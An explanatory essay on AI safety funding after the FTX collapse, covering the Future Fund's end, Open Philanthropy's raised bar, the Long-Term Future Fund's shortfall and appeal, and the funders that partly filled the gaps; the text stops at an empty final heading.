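# Whether AI safety became funding-constrained again after the FTX collapse

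## The FTX Future Fund and what its end took away, 2022

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. AI companies employ some of its researchers. Charitable donors fund much of the rest: independent research groups, some university labs, training programmes, and people working alone on a stipend. Most of that charitable money comes from a few very rich donors, one of whom lost his fortune in November 2022 when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy. The collapse also ended the Future Fund, a grant programme less than nine months old that had already become one of the largest new sources of money for work on AI risk.

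Before FTX collapsed, people in the field had mostly complained of too few researchers and good projects. In 2023 several funders said they could no longer pay for projects they judged good. Whether AI safety became short of money again, and how badly and for how long, depends partly on what "short" means.

### What it means to be short of money

Benjamin Todd (2022), in *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, described how a donor would ideally spend: rank every opportunity by how much good it does per dollar, pay for the best first, and go down the list until the money runs out. The value for money of the last project paid for is the *funding bar*. A *marginal grant* is one that happens only because a little more money came in, so it shows what a further donation buys. Take five invented projects, with benefit in arbitrary units:

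| Project | Cost | Benefit per $1 million | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 million | 10 | $2 million |
| B | $3 million | 8 | $5 million |
| C | $2 million | 5 | $7 million |
| D | $3 million | 4 | $10 million |
| E | $2 million | 2 | $12 million |

A funder with $10 million pays for A to D and stops. The bar is 4, and D is the marginal grant. If a donor then withdraws $3 million, the money runs out after C, the bar rises to 5, and D gets nothing although the funder still thinks it is worth paying for. *Funding-constrained* means short of money for projects that a funder has judged worth the cost. The funder loses 30 per cent of its budget but only about 18 per cent of the benefit (12 units of 66), because it drops the weakest project first.

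*Room for more funding* is the extra money that an organisation or field could use well now, beyond what it will receive anyway. In the example, a funder left with $7 million and unwilling to go below a value of 4 has room for $3 million more. *Absorptive capacity* is the rate at which a field can turn extra money into useful work, and people, leaders, organisations and grantmakers all limit it. If nobody is available to run C and D, half of the original $10 million goes unspent, and any money from another donor would go unspent too.

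Todd's main point was that all this is a matter of degree, since more money always buys something but each further dollar buys less. He thought doubling the bar would change few decisions, while a fivefold or tenfold change might affect many. Funders also never see the full list of projects. Applications arrive month by month and nobody can score them precisely, so a funder that says its bar has risen is judging the projects it has seen and guessing about the rest.

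### The belief that money was plentiful

Todd himself had helped to spread the word "overhang". *Is effective altruism growing?*, his 2021 article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compared the money available to effective altruism with the number of people in it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and its donors and members have supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Todd guessed that donors had committed about $46 billion and that this sum had grown by about 37 per cent a year since 2015, while the number of active members, about 7,400, had lately grown by 10 to 20 per cent. He concluded that the movement was short of people who could think of ways to spend large sums well, run big projects and evaluate grants.

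Within AI safety, *How to turn money into AI safety?*, an essay from the same period, assumed that donors had money they would happily spend and asked what stopped them. It said that new researchers needed training and few organisations could employ them, but it did not consider talent itself the obstacle. Each new hire also needed supervision from someone experienced, which limited how fast a group could grow, and funders could not vet unknown applicants well enough to take the risk. One reader replied that existing groups could not absorb many more people because they did not yet understand the problem well enough to divide it into pieces.

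By the spring of 2022 the supposed surplus looked even larger. In *EA and the current funding situation*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2022) put the wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, at $24 billion, and noted that Bankman-Fried meant to give nearly all of it away. Spending only a 5 per cent return on the movement's assets would mean spending about $2 billion a year. MacAskill called this level of spending a "truly enormous challenge" in areas such as AI risk, where few or no organisations could use such sums. He acknowledged that the total might fall a long way, "especially if FTX crashes".

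These estimates measured wealth, which is a poor guide to how much grant money a researcher can get. By Todd's figures, the movement was giving away about $420 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of what donors had committed. FTX's founders accounted for more than a third of the $46 billion, but as of 2021 they had given only millions a year because their holdings were hard to sell. Todd warned in the same piece that FTX's value could easily fall by 80 per cent. Markets turned before FTX failed. In mid-2022 Todd guessed that the bar for *longtermist funding* had dropped from perhaps 10 units in 2015 to 2, and had since risen to 3. Longtermist funding is aimed at the long-run future, and in practice goes mostly to work on AI risk and pandemics and to building the community that does this work.

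### What the Future Fund paid for

The Future Fund was meant to turn some of this wealth into grants quickly. When it launched in February 2022, it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could manage up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Nick Beckstead ran it with Leopold Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Bankman-Fried provided most of the money, with contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. The team wanted projects that could one day spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and its main goal for 2022 was to test new ways of giving money away at scale.

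In one test, the FTX Future Fund held an open call that gave applicants three weeks, until 21 March, and drew more than 1,700 applications. According to the fund's June 2022 update, it funded 69 of them, or 4 per cent. It funded only 18 per cent of the fifth that first reviewers thought deserved fairly close consideration. The fund had more money than it could place, so a shortage of money does not explain the low acceptance rate. The team had hoped that technology founders from outside the movement would come forward, but few did. Most of the promising applications came from people already in the field, which fits the older complaint about a shortage of people and projects.

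The fund's other large test was regranting, which gave independent part-time grantmakers their own budgets. *The Future Fund's regranting program* (2022) argues that large funders often miss good opportunities, which these grantmakers might find. More than 100 people eventually had budgets, ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked their recommendations mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund set aside over $100 million for six months of the program. By mid-June the regrantors had committed about $31 million, and more than half of them had made no grants.

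Some onlookers thought the Future Fund was giving money away too quickly. Beckstead replied in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* that a typical grant needed a recommendation, a check for red flags, a second endorsement and an independent sign-off. He wrote that the team could stay small because it relied on regrantors and more than a dozen outside advisers.

By the June update the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them but only $20 million of the money. Sixty of those 76 came through regrantors, who backed newcomers as well as organisations. They gave $5 million to Ought for a research assistant built on language models, $37,500 to Thomas Kwa for safety research, and $3,000 to $20,000 each to more than 20 students, most of them working on AI safety. Fortune (2022) reported a total of $160 million in awards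 by 1 September. The AI safety grants in the fund's public database from February to August total roughly $32 million. At that pace the fund would have given the field more than $60 million in a full year, although a new fund's first months may be a poor guide to its later ones.

Much larger figures circulated after the collapse. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, cited a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of this, $500 million was an investment in the AI company Anthropic. The remaining amount, about $30 million, is close to the database figure. The investment bought shares, which FTX's bankruptcy estate could sell to repay creditors, and independent researchers could not have applied for any of that money.

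### Closure, unpaid grants and repayment claims

In early November 2022, a news report on the ties between FTX and Bankman-Fried's trading firm prompted customers to withdraw their money, much of which FTX had already spent or given away. The Future Fund's team resigned as the exchange failed. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) dates the resignations to 10 November, while Reuters dates them to the following day, when FTX filed for bankruptcy. In their resignation post, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to.

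When the Future Fund collapsed, the projects that lost their money were those it had promised to fund but had not yet paid, both good and middling. An orderly budget cut would have dropped the weakest projects first. Some of the people involved had already given up other plans.

Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reported that Korbinian Kettnaker had begun a four-year PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not arrived by November. The college gave Kettnaker until 31 January to find other funding. Kettnaker found none and left on 1 February. Larger institutions had more to fall back on. Fortune reported that when another Bankman-Fried charity paused its remaining payments to the news organisation ProPublica, ProPublica's leaders told staff that other resources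 would keep the work going.

People who had already received their grants worried instead that they might have to return them. Under American bankruptcy law, payments made within 90 days before a filing may have to be returned to the estate, which for FTX meant payments since mid-August. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month and threatened legal action against those who did not, though it did not mention the Future Fund by name. One American student with more than $150,000 told Howcroft about trying to give it back, while others waited. Mark Felger, a lawyer contacted by about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million, said in April that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand. The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to bring claims, so until November 2024 grantees could not be sure that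 they wouldn't have to repay the money, even if they had already spent it on rent or salaries.

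## Higher bars and public appeals for money, November 2022 to December 2023

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and the obvious place for grantees who had lost FTX funding to turn. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It had no money in FTX. Yet in November 2022, as the exchange was failing, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants.

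### The pause at Open Philanthropy

Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, gave three reasons for a higher bar, only the first of which came from FTX's collapse. First, with the Future Fund gone, many of its projects would now come to Open Philanthropy for funding, so it would have to turn down a larger share of applicants. Second, Open Philanthropy's own assets had fallen, partly because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had dropped. Third, the longtermist community kept growing, and so did Open Philanthropy's annual spending on it.

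Alexander Berger, the other chief executive, wrote that assets fell by roughly half over the course of 2022 and had regained about half of that loss by March 2024 (Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*). Despite the fall, Karnofsky expected to spend billions of dollars on longtermist grants over the coming decades. Open Philanthropy had to decide how fast to spend its money, but it was never about to run out.

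During the pause it honoured existing commitments and kept making urgent grants, mostly small ones, that seemed likely to clear any new bar. It also invited applications from FTX Future Fund grantees who had never received promised money, or who had received money and wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Staff held these applications to the usual standard, with some allowance for the value of stability, and warned that a sizeable fraction might fail. They turned down a suggestion to insure grantees against repayment claims.

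Open Philanthropy later recorded $753,162 in grants to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers. The total cost of the rescue was higher, because this figure excludes grants to organisations.

### How Open Philanthropy set its new bar

The pause ended around the turn of the year. In Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), Karnofsky explained how staff had chosen the new bar. They ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX-linked funders. They placed one grant above another if they would pick it when they could make only one of the two. Where a project's first million dollars looked much more useful than its second, they could rank the two amounts separately. They then sorted the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1.

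Next they needed a budget, so they estimated how much yearly spending would use up the capital available for longtermist grants in 20 to 50 years. If the capital earns a real return r, and the funder spends the same share s of the starting sum each year for T years, then:

s = r / (1 − 1/(1 + r)^T)

At a return of 5 per cent, s is about 8 per cent for a 20-year plan and 5.5 per cent for a 50-year plan. For a hypothetical $1 billion fund, that means spending $80 million or $55 million a year, so adding 30 years to the plan cuts the annual budget by less than a third. To estimate the size of the fund, staff assumed that longtermist work would eventually receive 30 to 50 per cent of Open Philanthropy's money, compared with about 30 per cent until then.

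Finally they compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier and, with what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition", set the bar at tier 4. They would fund tier 5 grants only under certain conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate. By dollar value, about 40 per cent of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants from those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70 per cent tier 5. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55 per cent still qualified.

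Yet he expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise. Both can be true because the 55 per cent refers only to the old set of projects. Suppose a funder spent $100 million on that set, and $55 million would pass the new bar. If the pool of similar projects grows by about 80 per cent, the ones above the bar cost about $100 million again. Former FTX grantees enlarged the pool at once, and the field was already growing. Berger estimated in 2024 that fundable opportunities above the bar had increased by around 50 per cent a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. The budget could therefore hold steady even as many applicants who would once have got a grant were turned down. According to Berger, grants for reducing catastrophic risks did not increase much in 2023.

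A reader asked whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as valuable as before. Karnofsky had no good answer, because ranking grants doesn't show how much better one is than another. Berger later offered a rough argument. Open Philanthropy had expected FTX's founders to give tens of billions of dollars eventually, and their ruin more than halved the future funding it expected for catastrophic risks from all sources. By default, Open Philanthropy assumes that benefit grows with the logarithm of spending, which means that halving total spending doubles the value of the marginal dollar. This argument relies on expected funding, though, and Berger conceded that the expectation had been badly wrong, while the Future Fund's actual grants were far smaller.

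Open Philanthropy had agreed to help fund the purchase of Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when FTX's promises made money look abundant. The grant no longer qualified after Open Philanthropy raised its bar for funding, and it asked the charity that owned the abbey to sell it.

Some readers of Karnofsky's post objected to budgeting for 50 years of safety research when AI might transform the world within 20. One suggested spending the AI money within five to ten years. Open Philanthropy replied that it might want extra capital for a "crunch time" shortly before such AI arrived, when it would be clearer what to fund, and that even a 10 to 25 per cent chance of slower progress was a reason to hold some money back. Staff had also looked through the projects ranked below the funding line and did not think they were strong enough to justify faster spending.

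Karnofsky also wrote that spending could roughly double before it would exhaust the capital within 20 years. By the formula above, this implies planned spending of about 4 per cent of the capital a year, less than the assumed return. Open Philanthropy was short of money only relative to what it wanted to keep for later, although this made no difference to the applicants it rejected.

### Word of a reversal

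By the summer of 2023, people who lived on small grants were talking about a shortage too. In July the AI safety researcher John Wentworth wrote, in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, that the field's bottleneck had switched from people and projects to money "within the past month or two". Wentworth was not a grantmaker and said the claim rested mostly on word of mouth. One example was Lightspeed Grants, a new funder whose recent round had reportedly drawn far more promising applications than it could pay for. The other was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was paying for Wentworth's own work. Wentworth did not know whether the shortage would last.

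The funders themselves provide better evidence of the change. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that a lack of good opportunities had historically been the main limit on Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending. By 2022 longtermist fields could absorb more money, just as Open Philanthropy's assets were falling.

The date of the change is harder to establish, since Open Philanthropy had raised its bar half a year before Wentworth's post. One commenter on the post thought that FTX's money, and the promise of more, had encouraged many people to start projects, who then overwhelmed the remaining funders' next grant rounds. That would explain the delay, though the commenter gave no figures to support it.

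Another commenter compared two funders' AI safety grants in 2022. Open Philanthropy spent more than $70 million, with a median grant of $239,000, while the LTFF spent about $5 million, with a median of $19,000. The commenter concluded that individuals and small projects were more funding-constrained than organisations. But a third commenter said Open Philanthropy staff had told them that their bottleneck was having too few qualified grantmakers to hand out the money fast enough.

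### What the Long-Term Future Fund could no longer buy

The LTFF documented its shortage of money in unusual detail. It belonged to EA Funds, which pools donations and passes them on as grants, and its part-time managers made many small grants to individuals. (It has since closed, as EA Funds announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.) Between March 2022 and March 2023, it funded 263 of 878 applications, with grants averaging about $35,000.

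One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, where zero meant no better than burning the money. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 by August. Managers scored precisely only near the threshold, so these numbers are a poor measure of how much more valuable a successful grant had to be. The effect on earlier grants is more informative. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote in *April 2023*, the fund's report on its recent grants, that the first increase alone would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022.

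In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund published *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like* to show donors what their money would buy. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, ranked the previous six months of applications by score and added up their costs from the top. He and Linch Zhang, one of the fund's managers, picked applications at random from each band of the list, and Zhang blended them into fictional examples.

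| Money for six months | Threshold | Examples of what the extra money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | above 2.9 | A year's stipend for a researcher with a machine-learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting AI models ($120,000); four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a gifted recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations ($75,000); two weeks' work on antitrust law and AI safety ($2,500) |
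| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD whose earlier grant had produced no substantial results to try a different field of safety research ($85,000); communications training for staff of longtermist organisations ($58,000) |

The fund then had about $1 million in reserves and firm promises. The projects at risk were mostly in the middle row, which look weaker than those above them but still plausible. Zhang described a typical borderline applicant as a recent graduate of a leading university with some evidence of commitment and a proposal the managers found unexciting. Such an applicant would have scored just above the old threshold of 2.0 and a little below 2.5.

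The bottom row shows that growing demand contributed to the shortage, along with lost donations. In mid-2023, it would have cost $7.5 million to fund six months of applications scoring at least 2.0. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, but the fund had never spent that much in six months because too few applications met it. The fund received about 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, and their average quality also rose, so it could not have kept its old threshold even with steady income.

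Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund and also worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that FTX's collapse had brought in some of the extra applications, made each decision harder, and left at least one manager overwhelmed by the aftermath. The average applicant waited 54 days for an answer.

By 3 July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had $992,871 left, about a month's spending. It put on hold about 40 per cent of the grants that had already cleared its bar, starting with the lowest-ranked. This is the clearest case of funding constraint in the episode. The managers did not tell everyone who was waiting. One person who had applied in late April wrote in a comment on the fund's report that two emails over four months had gone unanswered.

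### The appeal of August 2023

At the end of August the fund asked the public for help. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, wanted $6.2 million for the next six months: $1 million a month for grants and a total of $200,000 for running costs. They expected to raise about $700,000 from donors without any special effort. Open Philanthropy had promised $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million.

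| | Other donors | Open Philanthropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without an appeal | $0.70 million | $1.40 million | $2.10 million |
| Further donations, matched up to the cap | $1.05 million | $2.10 million | $3.15 million |
| Further donations, unmatched | $0.95 million | none | $0.95 million |
| Total | $2.70 million | $3.50 million | $6.20 million |

The appeal therefore had to raise $2 million more than donors would have given anyway. A few weeks earlier, EA Funds had estimated this amount at $1.27 million because it had divided the whole gap by three and overlooked the cap.

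Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought the next $1.3 million, including the match, would pay for some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Many came from people who had just finished SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and who needed money soon to continue their research. Fund managers have an interest in saying this during an appeal, but Habryka also said he was unsure about the value of funding beyond about $2 million, which makes his first claim easier to believe.

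Part of the gap was deliberate. In 2022 Open Philanthropy had provided about 40 per cent of the LTFF's money, mostly as fixed grants, and 84 per cent of the money for its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for building the effective altruism community. The chairs of both funds worked at Open Philanthropy. After the Future Fund closed, Open Philanthropy and EA Funds both wanted a funder that was visibly independent of Open Philanthropy, so that small projects would depend less on a single donor and feel freer to disagree with it. Open Philanthropy also wanted to protect its reputation from anything the funds might do. In August 2023 EA Funds announced that both chairs would step down and that Open Philanthropy would match outside donations for six months instead of making fixed grants. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy explained that the match was meant to amplify outside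 donors' judgement and was not necessarily a strong endorsement of the funds.

The new arrangement was not clearly a cut. The LTFF had been making grants worth $10 million to $12 million a year, and a 40 per cent share of that comes to $2 million to $2.5 million per half-year, less than the cap of $3.5 million. But the money now depended on what other donors gave, and the $700,000 expected from them would have unlocked only $1.4 million. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, similarly attributed the first rise in the bar, at the end of 2022, to the loss of money across the field, and the later rises to the LTFF's own lack of cash.

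In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Ask Us Anything* (September 2023), one reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy could have funded these projects itself if they were so good. A grantmaker there replied that only about 10 per cent of the LTFF's better applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy, which had no open call for direct work on AI safety at the time. Only one person at Open Philanthropy worked full-time on technical AI safety grants. According to Berger's figures, this shortage arose because its grants for reducing catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff responsible for them only doubled. The largest funder therefore had money but too little time to assess small applications. Those applications went to the LTFF, which could not pay for them and whose managers were also short of time.

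The appeal worked fairly quickly. By 13 September donors had given or firmly promised the LTFF about $1.1 million, which matching raised to $3.3 million. Linch Zhang wrote that the fund was no longer "very funding constrained" for the next six months, although it could spend only about $550,000 a month and its target was $1 million. By 21 December donors had used up the match, so the appeal had raised at least $5.25 million. The bar for grants peaked around September and by March 2024 had fallen to roughly its early 2023 level, which was still higher than before FTX failed. Over those 11 months the LTFF accepted 19 per cent of applications, compared with 37 per cent between January 2022 and April 2023.

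The Infrastructure Fund did less well. By 21 December it had drawn only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match, and Zhang did not expect donors to use up the rest before the offer expired at the end of January. Some donors doubted the value of the fund's work. One wrote that volunteers could run most student groups as effectively as the organisers the fund paid. By the end of March 2024, however, the fund had $2.3 million in reserve, according to Zhang (2024).

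## Who filled the gaps and which gaps stayed, 2023 to 2025

The LTFF provided only a small part of the field's money. In 2023 it gave AI safety about $4.3 million, while Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was the second-largest funder at about $30 million. Whether the field recovered from the loss of the Future Fund depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the SFF and any new funders.

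### The money year by year

The sums below are for AI safety, except in the SFF's row, which covers everything it funded.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | over $70 million | $46 million | about $50 million for technical research alone | at least $40 million planned in one call for technical research |
| SFF, all causes | $18.1 million | $42.3 million | $24.0 million | about $34 million |
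| LTFF | about $5 million | $4.3 million | over $5 million planned | no comparable figure |
| Future Fund | $32 million, to August | none | none | none |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals up to 2024 come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. For 2025, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of the fund's money at 86 per cent.

The four funders gave AI safety between $107 million and $125 million in 2022, depending on how much of the SFF's money went to AI that year. In 2023 the remaining three gave about $80 million, a quarter to a little over a third less. The end of the Future Fund removed $32 million, but Open Philanthropy's recorded spending also fell by about $24 million.

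That second fall may partly reflect how the grants are counted. Open Philanthropy often makes grants that last several years, and the table counts the full amount in the year of the award. In 2021, for example, it gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley $11 million to spend over five years. That is about $2.2 million a year, but all of it counts towards 2021. A year with few such awards therefore looks leaner in the table than it was for organisations still spending earlier grants. The Future Fund's figure could be too high because it may include grants that the fund never paid.

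The count also leaves out smaller funds, most individual donors, university money, and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. A rough estimate of that company spending at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, is $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplies the size of each team by typical pay, then doubles the result to cover overheads. Broader definitions give much larger totals. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times the philanthropic total for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, several times any figure in the table. The table is better for following changes at particular funders than for measuring the whole field.

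### How much the SFF replaced

The SFF recruits temporary "recommenders" for each grant round. Each recommender states how valuable it would be to give every applicant another dollar, at every level of funding (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Software then goes through the recommenders in turn, giving some of each one's budget to the applicant that recommender most values funding at that point. The recommenders discuss the results, revise their numbers and run the software again. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

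The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, according to its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). Suppose two recommenders each have $300,000 to hand out in steps of $100,000. The first rates successive steps for project X at 10, 6 and 2, and for project Y at 5, 4 and 3. The second thinks little of either but rates steps for project Z at 9, 7 and 4. The first funds two steps of X and one of Y, while the second puts everything into Z. Z gets the most money even if the first recommender would have given it nothing. A project that Open Philanthropy had turned down therefore had a real second chance.

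The SFF gave out $24 million more in 2023 than in 2022. If AI's share of its money was the same in both years, AI safety received about $17 million of the increase, roughly half of what the Future Fund had given it in seven months. In the second half of 2023 the SFF's own process recommended only $9.2 million, at the low end of its forecast, and another $9.6 million came through a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. Tallinn had filled a large part of the gap for one year without committing to do so every year, and in 2024 the SFF's total fell by more than 40 per cent.

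### Newer sources of money

Lightspeed Grants came closest to what the Future Fund had done. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, set it up with Tallinn as the main donor. Its 2023 grants ranged from $1,000 for interpretability tools to nearly $500,000 for a research group, and dozens went to individuals. About 600 applicants had asked for roughly $150 million in total. Lightspeed could pay for about 6 per cent of that, though nobody published how many of the other applications were worth funding. Lightcone later stopped working on Lightspeed. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, said this was in substantial part because Open Philanthropy had cut its support for everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong.

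Manifund, a crowdfunding site, revived the Future Fund's other method by giving independent regrantors budgets to make grants. It had about $2 million for this in 2023, while the Future Fund had set aside more than $100 million. Some of Manifund's money went to existing funders. When Zhang raised money for the LTFF through Manifund, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave it much of his regranting budget. He thought this somewhat defeated the purpose of regranting but was justified because the LTFF was short of money.

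Companies and governments offered larger sums for narrower purposes:

- In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a $10 million fund, mainly for better ways to test AI models and provoke them into misbehaving.
- In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in "Superalignment" grants for technical research on controlling very capable AI. Graduate students and individuals could apply as well as university labs and nonprofits.
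- The US National Science Foundation planned $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, open to American universities and nonprofits. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of it.
- The British government put £100 million into a taskforce in April 2023, which became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute.

The first three add up to $40 million, more than the Future Fund's recorded grants to AI safety. But of these, only OpenAI's grants were open to the independent researchers and students whom the Future Fund's regrantors had supported, and they covered only technical work on topics OpenAI had chosen. None of the three would have paid for a policy group or a career change. The British money was more than the three main charitable funders gave in total in 2023, but most of it went to building a team inside government. A later £8.5 million British government scheme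 offered grants to outside researchers.

### Small grants that nobody made

In November 2023, after its appeal had eased the worst of the shortage, the LTFF published ten more fictional examples, this time of applications it had narrowly turned down for lack of money. They included a software engineer with seven years' experience who wanted six months' support to move into AI safety ($50,000), a doctoral student who needed 16 months to finish a thesis on how AI systems can learn the wrong goals ($100,000), and a British think-tank fellow in Washington who needed an immigration lawyer to qualify for a US government job ($10,000). The ten would have cost $467,000 in total, about 1 per cent of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year.

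A year later the Long-Term Future Fund published a similar list. It included $60,000 for six months' research on detecting deception in language models, $25,000 for a legal scholar to finish a book on governing catastrophic AI risks, and $6,000 for an engineer to spend weekends on interpretability. This list is weaker evidence because it mixes narrow rejections with narrow acceptances without marking which is which, as one reader complained. But around the same time Zhang wrote that the fund was still turning away many applications it expected to be very valuable. Zhang was raising money and had reason to stress this. Even so, readers can judge for themselves whether the examples are worth the money, and most seem at least as strong as the borderline cases of August 2023.

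Other funders were poorly suited to fund these projects. The SFF's median AI safety grant was about $100,000, four times the LTFF's, and nearly all the SFF's 2024 grants went to charities or projects hosted by charities. Open Philanthropy issued its first call for AI governance proposals in 2024, and individuals could apply. But a typical first grant would be $200,000 to $2 million a year, according to *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*.

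### What Good Ventures would not pay for

A different gap opened in 2024, when Good Ventures decided to leave several areas, which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving, and, by default, not to enter new ones. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and it provides most of the money for the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. The decision had little to do with how much money there was. Moskovitz explained that each area took his attention and caused him worry, as well as using money, and that he found this hard to bear for work he wasn't convinced by.

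The areas that Good Ventures stopped funding were not all in AI safety, but some AI safety groups lost their largest possible donor. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd (2024) listed many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be conscious, outreach to high-school students, and the "rationality" community around LessWrong. Todd added others that Good Ventures was not funding, or not funding fully, including many think tanks outside America, which did not want to appear to be under foreign influence, and political campaigns, to which foundations cannot contribute. Organisations in these categories had access to perhaps a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Todd, who had just served as an SFF recommender, guessed that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other organisations did.

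People at Open Philanthropy thought some accounts overstated the withdrawal. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI policy grants, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures considered itself the wrong funder for some right-of-centre advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and that Good Ventures had no general aversion to right-of-centre groups. Open Philanthropy also recommended some of these groups to other donors. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider research on AI consciousness and a wider range of right-of-centre policy work.

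The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) covered part of the gap. It had planned to spend $5 million to $15 million in its main 2024 round and spent nearly $20 million, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, received $518,000, and Lightcone received a similar amount. The largest grant, $1.6 million, went to the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy was not funding. Todd thought good projects remained unfunded despite this spending. The researcher Richard Ngo replied that Todd's argument had persuaded him to sell $200,000 more of his OpenAI shares to donate sooner.

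The director of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and blamed grantmakers who came from research and used no written criteria. If the director was right, the same grantmakers would have spent most of a larger budget on more research. The SFF gave the group $288,000 in 2024.

### The need for a second funder

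Some organisations could have had more money from Good Ventures but did not want it. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that many of its best grantees wanted only a minority of their income from any single source. Suppose a group needs $2 million, wants no more than half its income from Good Ventures, and has raised $700,000 elsewhere. It can accept only $700,000 from Good Ventures, which leaves it $600,000 short even if Good Ventures would give more. Another donor's $300,000 would close the gap, because the group could then accept $300,000 more from Good Ventures.

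Who their donors were mattered particularly to policy groups, since politicians look at who pays for advice. A European group benefits from European donors, and a conservative group from conservative donors. Open Philanthropy estimated that it could usually find projects for outside donors to fund that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. It gave this figure in an appeal to donors and showed no calculation, though the figure is in line with Todd's guess about the bar. From 2025, the SFF offered some grants as matching pledges, which would pay out only if the recipient found other donors.

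### Open Philanthropy's change of pace

Open Philanthropy also came to think it had spent too little itself. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that its spending on technical safety research, roughly $50 million committed in 2024, had been "too slow". He gave two reasons, neither of which was a lack of money. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior people, and a search for an outside expert to lead the work had failed. Staff had also been disappointed by earlier technical grants and were slow to see that more capable AI models were making such research more useful.

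Peter Favaloro took over the technical grants in late 2024 and built a new team. Its first big step, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), offered about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. That was equal to most of what the whole technical programme had committed in 2024. But Favaloro had also written that when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. More grantmakers would therefore help only if they could also help create such projects.

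### Talent or money

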